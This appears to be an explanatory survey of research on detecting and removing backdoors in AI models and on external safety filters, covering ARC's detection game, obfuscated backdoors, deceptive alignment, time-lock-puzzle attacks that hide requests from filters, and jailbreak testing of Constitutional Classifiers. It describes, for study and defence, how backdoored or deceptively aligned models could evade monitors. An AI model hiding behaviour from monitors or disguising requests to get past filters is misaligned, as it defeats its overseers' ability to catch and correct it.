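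| Share of inputs affected (ε) | Win rate that relearning guarantees | Highest win rate possible against the simple attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (no better than guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The hidden constant therefore lies between about 1/2 and 15. Its exact value matters little when the backdoor is very rare, but when the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the theorem does not establish whether the defender can do much better than guess.

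Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, even though they are harder to find in ordinary testing. The defender already has the suspect input, and the rarer the backdoor, the more samples the defender can learn from without encountering the altered behaviour.

For large models, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect very few inputs. If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of about a billion, relearning provably beats guessing only when the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 billion. ARC notes that neural networks often learn much better than VC theory predicts, and that this would also help the defence, since it relies on learning.

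### What an efficient detector can achieve

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but a defender limited to polynomial time can use the same strategy if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples from any distribution, very probably finds a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class can be defended efficiently, as long as the backdoor is rare enough.

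Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. One artificial example is a collection of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. Nobody can learn these functions efficiently from examples, but the attacker cannot backdoor them, because no other function in the class is close enough to the original.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspect input and reject it if the leaf is unusually deep.

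Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^40, about a trillion. A leaf at depth k, which the tree reaches after k questions, covers one input in 2^k. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, at least one input in 2^(a+b) reaches the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. But a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a depth of 20 or more in a tree with 1,000 leaves. The trigger's leaf is therefore almost certainly at a depth of less than 20 in the original tree and more than 20 in the backdoored one. A defender who rejects inputs that reach a depth of 20 or more wins about 99.9% of the time.

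Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of learning a replacement. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, where a similar check fails. A logical formula gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, but every gate in it regularly receives every combination of signals on random inputs, so a monitor that looked for unusual signals at individual gates would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that switches on only when all but one of the inputs are 1. Checking whether single units behave unusually could likewise miss a backdoor in a neural network.

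### How obfuscation defeats the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. In the proof, the original function is pseudorandom. Someone with its secret key can compute every answer, but to anyone else the answers look random. The attacker obfuscates the program so that its code does not reveal the key.

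The backdoored program contains a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger. The program stores a wrong answer for the trigger. The attacker obfuscates this program as well.

We can see why the defender cannot tell the original program from the backdoored one by comparing each with an intermediate program that contains the punctured key but stores the right answer. The intermediate program behaves like the original on every input, so no efficient defender can distinguish the two after obfuscation. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored answer. Someone who has only the punctured key cannot predict the right answer for the trigger any better than a coin toss, so they cannot tell whether the stored answer is right. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than chance at telling the original program from the backdoored one.

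Relearning does not help, because the function's outputs on other inputs give no usable information about its output on the trigger. A defender with unlimited time could try every key, so the limit is purely computational.

This result rules out more than the 2022 theorems do, since the defender fails even when it has the trigger. But the original function in the proof does nothing useful, so the theorem does not show that monitors fail on the models companies deploy. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size.

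### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment breaks

ARC studied this game mainly for what it might reveal about deceptive alignment. In the analogy, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, and f* is one that cooperates during training but not on certain other inputs. The input distribution is the training data, and the trigger is an input that suggests training is over. Runtime detection is relevant because a developer can monitor a deployed model and intervene when the monitor raises an alarm.

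The statistical theorem seems encouraging at first. ARC argues that if the cooperative and deceptive models differed on much more than a 1/VC fraction of training inputs, the developer's feedback would correct the bad behaviour often enough to remove it. Any deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough for a defender with unlimited compute to catch.

ARC doubts that this conclusion carries over to deceptive alignment. Relearning works because the trigger is random, so the defender can avoid it by drawing fresh samples. A deceptively aligned model would work out whether it was in training. Learning a new model from scratch could also reproduce the deception, since the worry is that ordinary learning produced it. If the relearned models were deceptive too, they would give the same output as the original on the suspect input, and the monitor would accept that input.

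Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that averages over many functions close to the one the defender received, and find that it works almost as well as relearning. ARC is sceptical of applying such methods to deceptive alignment, because the methods favour "normal" functions over strange ones, and reasoning about how to achieve a goal may be general enough to count as normal.

The impossibility theorem assumes an adversary who knows the defender's strategy and picks the worst possible function for the defender. Ordinary training doesn't select functions this way, so the theorem is also less alarming here.

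Mechanistic defences may carry over better. If a monitor could detect the process by which a model infers that it is no longer in training, the trigger would not need to be random. Researchers have tried a simpler version by training probes on the internal activity of real models, which a later section covers. But decision trees are one of the few cases where anyone has proved that a mechanistic defence works.

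### Using the training record

ARC proposes using the training record to get around this problem. In the obfuscated construction, a full record of the attacker's work would contain the unpunctured key, which gives the right answer for the trigger. A developer that trains its own model has a comparable record. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation or the attacker must learn the original function from a dataset.

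This is a promising response to the theorem, but the defender also has to know what to look for in the record. In the construction, the defender knows that the useful item is a short key. The record of a large training run contains an enormous quantity of numbers, and nobody knows which of them would reveal deception. A company that buys a finished model usually has no record, and if the seller supplied one, the company would have to verify that it was genuine.

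The record helps only if a model's bad behaviour also has an explanation that someone could extract from it. ARC believes such explanations exist, because of a more general belief about coincidences in mathematics.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

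The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which examines C together with a string of advice π, such that:

- if C has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
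- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is 1,024, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits have the property for a clear reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the ten final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short advice string can convey to the checker.

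The checker V would be complete but not sound. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has roughly a 37% chance of having property P. If some of these circuits have the property for no reason beyond this structure, V must accept them based on the structure alone, and will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most theorists doubt this equality, which would mean that whenever a search problem of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

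### Why it matters for detection

Property P resembles a safety claim that no input of a certain kind leads to an output of a certain kind. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argue that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a system. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and they would expect some inside AI models.

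They propose a version for neural networks, in which the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This is a coincidence only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that in very wide networks with random weights, the outputs approach independence as the number of layers grows if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Ordinary ReLU has an average above zero, so different inputs give increasingly similar outputs in deeper networks. Subtracting about 0.4 from each unit's output fixes this by bringing the average to zero.

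These are untrained networks, and the original conjecture is also about random circuits. A checker that wrongly accepted only 1% of random circuits might do far worse on trained models, which are not random. So even if the conjecture is true, it would not by itself provide a reliable test for deception.

The conjecture also guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. Suppose an attacker obfuscates a circuit that has property P for a simple reason. The advice could be the original circuit, the reason it has P, and the random numbers the attacker used to obfuscate it. A checker could repeat the obfuscation and confirm that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. This explanation would be short and easy to check, but an inspector with only the obfuscated circuit might have no efficient way to produce it. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the impossibility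 theorem for circuits, and finding the explanation may still require the training record.

### Where the work stood in 2026

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to a note on the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's confidence in its research plan depended partly on the conjecture, but ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) showed that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

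The conjecture may never be settled. It would follow from NP = coNP, so refuting it without unproven assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP. A refutation based on a cryptographic assumption would be easier to obtain. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove it, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

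ARC has since moved to a goal that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes estimating a model's average behaviour from its structure, at least as accurately as one could by running the model on random inputs for the same amount of time. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one through random testing would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

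In one version of the proposal, a second algorithm tracks the training process and builds an explanation as the model learns. ARC hopes that this would take no more computation than training, so the total would at most double. By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched or beat sampling for some random networks, and partial results for a two-layer network in which only one layer was trained.

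Matolcsi (2025), who had left ARC that January, doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the plan would work, arguing that some regularities have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in text. An algorithm that accepted these as brute facts might also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and so miss deception. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed, and that the algorithm would now have to explain everything inside the model, taking only facts about the outside data as given. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the task more ambitious, and ARC has not yet done it for a realistic trained network.

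*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by another ARC researcher, argues that monitoring the training process is necessary because of obfuscation, but describes the work on identifying structure as half-baked. ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and the researcher wrote that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the 2024 game, would flag an output that looks good but that the model produced for unusual reasons. ARC has mostly put it on hold, and nobody has yet stated it as a precise conjecture.

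## Removing backdoors without finding them

A bank that cannot tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to remove one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands. You can't see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. They prove that for some tasks a defender can remove a model's backdoors in the same way, even those that no efficient inspector could detect.

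The proofs use an idea from the 1980s called random self-reducibility. A task has this property if you can work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to randomly chosen questions of the same kind.

### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 1,000, so that 700 + 500 gives 200. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, which are independent random choices. A user who wants x + y picks a random number u and calls P three times:

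1. Add u to x.
2. Subtract u from y.
3. Add the two results.

With u = 123, the calls are 700 + 123 = 823, 500 − 123 = 377 and 823 + 377 = 200. Each call is right with probability 0.85, so the final answer is right with probability at least 0.85³, or about 0.61. A single direct call is right more often on average, but if P is wrong about 700 + 500, the direct call will be wrong every time. Each new u gives the three-call method another chance to be right, so the user can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. With 101 runs, the right answer gets a majority about 99% of the time, and more runs make errors rarer.

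This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent of each other and of the user's question. An attacker could break this independence by making P's answer one too high whenever it adds something to 700. This error affects only 0.1% of additions, but step 1 always adds something to 700, so almost every run returns 201 and the majority vote selects that wrong answer.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a different way of choosing the random questions that solves this problem and works for any polynomial when the arithmetic is modulo a prime. For addition, the user picks two random numbers b and c, then uses P to compute (x + b) + (y + c) and (x + 2b) + (y + 2c). Twice the first answer minus the second is x + y.

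Each of these questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any addition, whatever x and y are. If P is wrong on 15% of additions, the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 30%, even if the attacker chose the errors to target x and y. A majority vote over repeated trials will therefore usually give the correct sum. To defeat the vote, the attacker would have to corrupt so many answers that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the errors.

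### What counts as removal

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that maliciously picks one of the many functions accurate enough for a buyer to accept. Mitigation is secure if the cleaned model's output is essentially the same as that of a "canonical" model the attacker had no part in choosing, such as one the bank could have trained honestly itself. The cleaned model may still make ordinary mistakes, but Snoogle cannot decide where they fall. Mitigation must also require fewer resources than training from scratch, since otherwise the bank could discard Snoogle's model and train its own.

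A global mitigator produces a complete clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and returns only the answer the clean model would give, which can take much less computation.

The guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate function, so it would also cover a flaw that ordinary training produced by accident. But it assumes that the model is a fixed function, and a model on Snoogle's own servers might change its answers if Snoogle noticed that a customer's queries were related.

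### Three kinds of task

The global result is for "Fourier-heavy" functions. Suppose each input is a list of values that are either 1 or −1. Any function of them is a weighted sum of products of those values. For example, the majority vote of three values a, b and c is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least some threshold τ, which is ½ here. An attacker who reverses the answer on 0.1% of inputs can change each weight by at most 0.002, so the same four products still have the largest weights. The defender finds them by querying the suspect model with the standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm, then discards the model and estimates the four weights from trusted examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

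Smaller weights require a more accurate model. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 inputs, τ is 1/32, and the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about 7 inputs in a million.

The two local results extend the method of Alam and Saalmann to real numbers, for tasks such as predicting a house's price when it is roughly a weighted sum of the house's features. The defender picks random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates from the answers to estimate the output at that input. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

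Choosing the points is harder with real numbers, because a point picked evenly along a line may not be a typical input. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the points picked evenly along a radius are within half a radius of the centre, compared with only one in 2^100 random points from the ball. An attacker could therefore corrupt this central region without affecting measured accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the defender can choose the points so that each one, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary input.

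| True answers are close to | Type of mitigation | Cost of mitigation | Cost of learning from scratch | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as a tree of depth log n | Global | Polynomial time | About n^(log n) time by a known method | Constant factor |
| A linear function of n numbers | Local | No labelled examples | At least about n examples | Up to 20n times |
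| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Local | No labelled examples | n to a power proportional to d | About (nd²)^d times |

The growth in error is a serious drawback. With 100 features and a linear task, the supplier's model must usually be within $1 of the true price to guarantee a cleaned prediction within $2,000, and the attacker can control where in that range the prediction falls. If the noise in the true prices is not malicious, a second method that uses some trusted examples reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and stops the attacker from shifting the average prediction. For a cubic polynomial with 100 features, the growth factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the guarantee is useless for most purposes.

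### Assumptions about the task, not the model

The defender has to know that the suspect model is accurate, which it can check with a modest number of trusted examples. It doesn't need to see the weights or know anything about how Snoogle trained the model. But the guarantee holds only if the true answers are close to a function of one of the three kinds and the inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these theorems.

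Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that, without any restriction on the distribution, cleaning a model through queries is in general no easier than learning a new one. If the true answers follow no pattern, the defender can't infer the answer they need from the answers to other questions. The pseudorandom functions of Christiano and colleagues defeat runtime detection for the same reason. The two sets of results are compatible because in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random, whereas here the attacker doesn't choose the task but may choose the input.

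Nobody has shown that language tasks have a suitable structure. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. Shifting both numbers in a sum gives another sum whose answer differs predictably, but there is no known way to turn a request to summarise a contract into several random requests whose answers combine to give the summary. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts either.

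### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing, the defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, applies more widely. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. This needs no formula for the task, but it relies on similar inputs usually having the same correct answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance

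R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies of a loan application get "reject", Snoogle would have to move the application by more than 1.16 to get it approved. If only 60% do, R is just 0.13. More noise can increase R, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

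The bank therefore needs to know roughly how large Snoogle's changes can be. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to evade it, for example by making larger changes. In the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor would make the classifier useless.

The 2024 paper's more basic objection is that smoothing guarantees that similar inputs get the same answer, but not that the answer is right. Suppose a tax authority buys a fraud detector from a company that keeps a secret list of favoured people. The company can train the detector to approve everything close to a favoured person's tax return. The noisy copies of that return then all fall in the corrupted region, so the smoothed detector approves the return with high confidence. The region is too small to affect measured accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues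 conclude that smoothing can work against small alterations to an honest model's inputs but is not an effective defence against a malicious trainer. Their own method avoids the problem by querying points spread across all inputs, only a small fraction of which the attacker can corrupt.

### When mitigation is possible but detection is not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether mitigation can succeed where runtime detection must fail. In their setting, the trainer is honest, and an attacker who has seen the trained model constructs an input to fool it. A detector must flag any input the model gets wrong, whereas a mitigator can instead answer it correctly. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs.

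For classification, they prove that a detector exists if and only if a mitigator does. A detector can serve as a mitigator by returning the model's answer along with any flag it raises. A mitigator can serve as a detector by comparing its own answer with the model's and flagging a mismatch, since only one answer can be right.

Gluch and Goldwasser acknowledge that this proof does not apply to malicious trainers. It also concerns suspect inputs, while the 2022 theorems concern whole models. A bank with a mitigator from the 2024 paper could still compare the mitigator's answers with those of Snoogle's model, but a mismatch might come from an ordinary mistake.

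The comparison fails for generative tasks because two good answers to the same prompt may be completely different. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level k is another input whose level is at least k + √k. Answering harder inputs takes more training data.

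The attacker repeatedly feeds the model its own answers until this produces an input the model cannot handle. For a model trained on 10,000 examples, this takes roughly 200 rounds, ignoring constants. The attacker then encrypts that input. Half of the task's ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so no efficient detector can identify this one as unusually hard.

The mitigator doesn't need to know how hard the input is. It draws about 100 new examples, which let it answer slightly harder inputs than any the attacker could have obtained from the model. The encryption scheme lets it compute an answer without decrypting the input. The proof assumes that this scheme and two other cryptographic tools exist. A later version of the paper gives a similar task in which the mitigator needs extra computing time instead of extra data. In both cases, the mitigator succeeds because it can use resources the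 published model did not have. The theorem shows that a proof that detection is impossible does not always rule out mitigation, but it does not provide a defence for real language models.

### Experiments on language models

Many methods for removing backdoors from language models, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), require the defender to know the trigger. Kaneko's defence needs examples of triggers, and Kaneko calls removal without detection the natural response when a defender cannot get such examples.

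In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and eight backdoors that each responded to a different three-word phrase. Depending on the backdoor, the model switched to French or German, changed the sentiment or capitalisation of its text, or printed a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger but not the bad behaviour.

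Removing one backdoor often weakened others that the researchers had not targeted. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But the two backdoors that printed a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Removing one backdoor weakened another more when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

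Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same procedure after finding that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways.

This approach is promising against careless attackers but comes with no guarantee. The backdoors in the experiment by Bouger and colleagues had similar triggers, and the researchers planted most of them the same way, which may have made transfer more likely. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose a fixed-sentence backdoor or search for another kind that survives removal. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to check whether the removal worked.

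## Filters placed outside the model

A company that can neither inspect a model nor clean it can still put a filter between the model and its users. A prompt filter examines each request before the model receives it, and an output filter examines each answer before the user sees it. Both are runtime detectors that can work without the model's weights, which makes them attractive to anyone relying on a model that someone else trained. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of either kind works.

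The theorems apply only to filters that let nearly all innocent requests through. The main theorem also assumes that the filter uses much less computation than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to align the filter.

### Puzzles that take a set time to solve

The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard example in 1996. The creator multiplies two secret primes to get a number n and picks a starting number. The solver has to square the starting number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so more computers do not help.

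Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and the puzzle is to start from 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by dividing 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long. For a puzzle with a trillion squarings, the solver has to do them all, while the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications. A large quantum computer could break this puzzle, but newer designs are based on lattice problems.

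### Hiding a request from a faster filter

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random bits, which would stand out in a prompt, so the attacker disguises it with a program that imitates the writing of innocent users. The program normally uses random bits to make choices as it writes, but the attacker supplies the puzzle and the encrypted request instead. The output reads like an ordinary prompt, and anyone with the same program can recover the puzzle and the encrypted request from it.

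The model in the theorem recovers the bits from every prompt, treats them as a puzzle, solves it and tries to decrypt a request. If the decryption succeeds, as it does with the attacker's prompt, the model answers the hidden request; if it fails, as it almost always does with an innocent prompt, the model answers normally. A filter that runs for much less time than the model can also recover the bits, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look random.

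The trick works only if innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle. A company can therefore block it without detecting anything, by limiting customers to a short list of requests that leaves no room for a puzzle.

If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, a filter counts as "much faster", and the theorem covers it, when it takes fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. For example, if ε is 1/2 and t is a trillion, the theorem covers filters that take up to about a million steps. It would not rule out a filter that takes ten billion steps, which is 1% of the steps needed to solve the puzzle.

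### Five theorems with different conditions

Ball and colleagues prove four more results by changing what the filter can do and whether the model helps the attacker.

| What the filter does | Filters covered | Does the model cooperate with the attacker? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Only those much faster than the model | No | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Blocks prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | Yes, they share a secret key | One-way functions exist |
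| Blocks prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | Yes, the model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
| Blocks outputs | Any that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | No, but the theorem chooses what counts as harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Rewrites or blocks prompts | Any that run in polynomial time and make only certain kinds of edit | Yes, they share a secret key | Some undetectable watermark survives those edits |

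The two results that use encryption keys cover more powerful filters because running longer doesn't give a filter the key. But someone has to build the matching key into the model, so these results concern a malicious trainer, as the 2022 backdoor theorems do.

In the result about outputs, the model hides a message in its answer behind a puzzle that no polynomial-time filter can solve. The answer counts as harmful because the theorem's measure of harm is computed by solving the puzzle and evaluating the message. Ball and colleagues interpret this measure as the answer's eventual effect on the world. This is an odd definition of harm, because dangerous instructions are useless to a person who cannot read them. A more realistic version uses an easier puzzle, which a determined user could solve after receiving the answer. The theorem then applies only to filters that do much less computation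 than that user.

The last result concerns filters that try to neutralise prompts by rewording them. It uses a watermark, a hidden pattern in text that only someone with the key can detect. The attacker watermarks an innocent-looking prompt, and the model misbehaves whenever it detects the mark. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, rewording does not help. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so a filter that rewrote prompts more freely might still work. However, it could also lose the user's meaning.

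### Whether safety has to be inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They mean that a developer cannot make a powerful, untrusted model safe by surrounding it with filters, and has to build safety into the model itself. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that auditors should have access to a model's weights and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

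The main construction gives some support to the first conclusion. Once the model has decoded the hidden request, it answers as if the user had typed it openly, so a model that reliably refused such requests would refuse this one too. But this works only if the developer is honest and knows how to train a model to refuse reliably, and the theorem does not show how to do that.

Auditors given the weights of a crude version of the model might notice its routine for solving puzzles. But Goldwasser, a co-author of the paper, had already helped prove that a trainer can hide some backdoors from anyone who reads the weights, so auditors with that access could still miss the flaw.

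The claim about spending goes further than the theorem, which compares the computation needed to run a filter and a model, not the budgets of research teams. The theorem also leaves open a wide range of filters that need more computation than those it rules out but less than the model.

### The dispute over a guardrail without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail of the kind that Ball and colleagues criticise. It would use a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. To check another AI's proposed action, the Scientist AI would consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If the probability were too high, the system would block the action. Bengio and colleagues require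 the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

Ball and colleagues reply that even a more capable guardrail may miss some dangerous outputs, and that their prompt theorems show it cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. They argue that agency is sometimes necessary, because in some situations an action's harm can be judged only by carrying it out. They also question why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the guardrail is equally capable.

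Bengio and his colleagues have a good answer to the last question. They propose the guardrail partly because other people may build AI agents despite the risks. An equally capable predictor would not replace such an agent unless someone let it choose and carry out actions, which would make it an agent too. The main theorem covers only filters much faster than the model, so it does not apply to a guardrail that must be as capable as the agent. The theorems about shared and public keys still apply, but only if someone has built a key into the agent.

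Judging an action also doesn't necessarily require carrying it out, because the guardrail could refuse any action whose consequences it cannot predict. In the output theorem, harmful answers look exactly like innocent ones, so the guardrail would have to refuse the innocent ones too. Refusing them might be acceptable for actions that could do irreversible damage, but it would make an everyday chatbot useless.

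Ball and colleagues leave the argument with Bengio out of the main text of their paper's conference version, but they still maintain that executing an output in the world is ultimately the only way to judge its harm. Their theorem proves this at most for the measure of harm they construct. A filter can recognise a command to delete a company's records without running it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a guardrail would guarantee absolute safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. Their later work addresses a different worry, which is that the guardrail itself might be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training it on a fixed dataset, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

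probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small but have not measured either for a real system.

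The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or adversarial queries, including prompt injection and requests hidden behind a time-lock puzzle. An honest guardrail that could not solve the puzzle would give the hidden request the same low risk as the innocent prompts it resembles. The 2026 argument gives reason to think that the guardrail would report its estimates honestly, but not that it could recognise a disguised request.

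### From a contrived model to deployed ones

The main theorem shows that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that no fast filter can protect. But the model in the proof searches every prompt for a puzzle, and there is no reason to think ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

Ball and colleagues respond that weaknesses cryptographers considered artificial have led to real attacks before. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case. Testers have also found ways past several deployed filters, sometimes with methods inspired by time-lock puzzles. Even so, the theorem cannot be used to predict how often a particular filter will fail on a particular model.

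The best public measurements come from Anthropic, which filters requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate prompt and output filters on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output filter reassesses the response as the model writes it and can stop the response partway through.

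The main concern was universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. A novice following a long and dangerous procedure would need reliable answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would be of limited use. The researchers invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One reported attack seemed to have succeeded, but an error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the filter raised an alarm.

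The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real user traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The long human test used the prototype, so the 2025 results do not show that a single system both withstood that test and had a low refusal rate.

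### Filters that use the model's own signals

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four successive designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Filter's computing cost, relative to the first design |
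|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads the prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a stronger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

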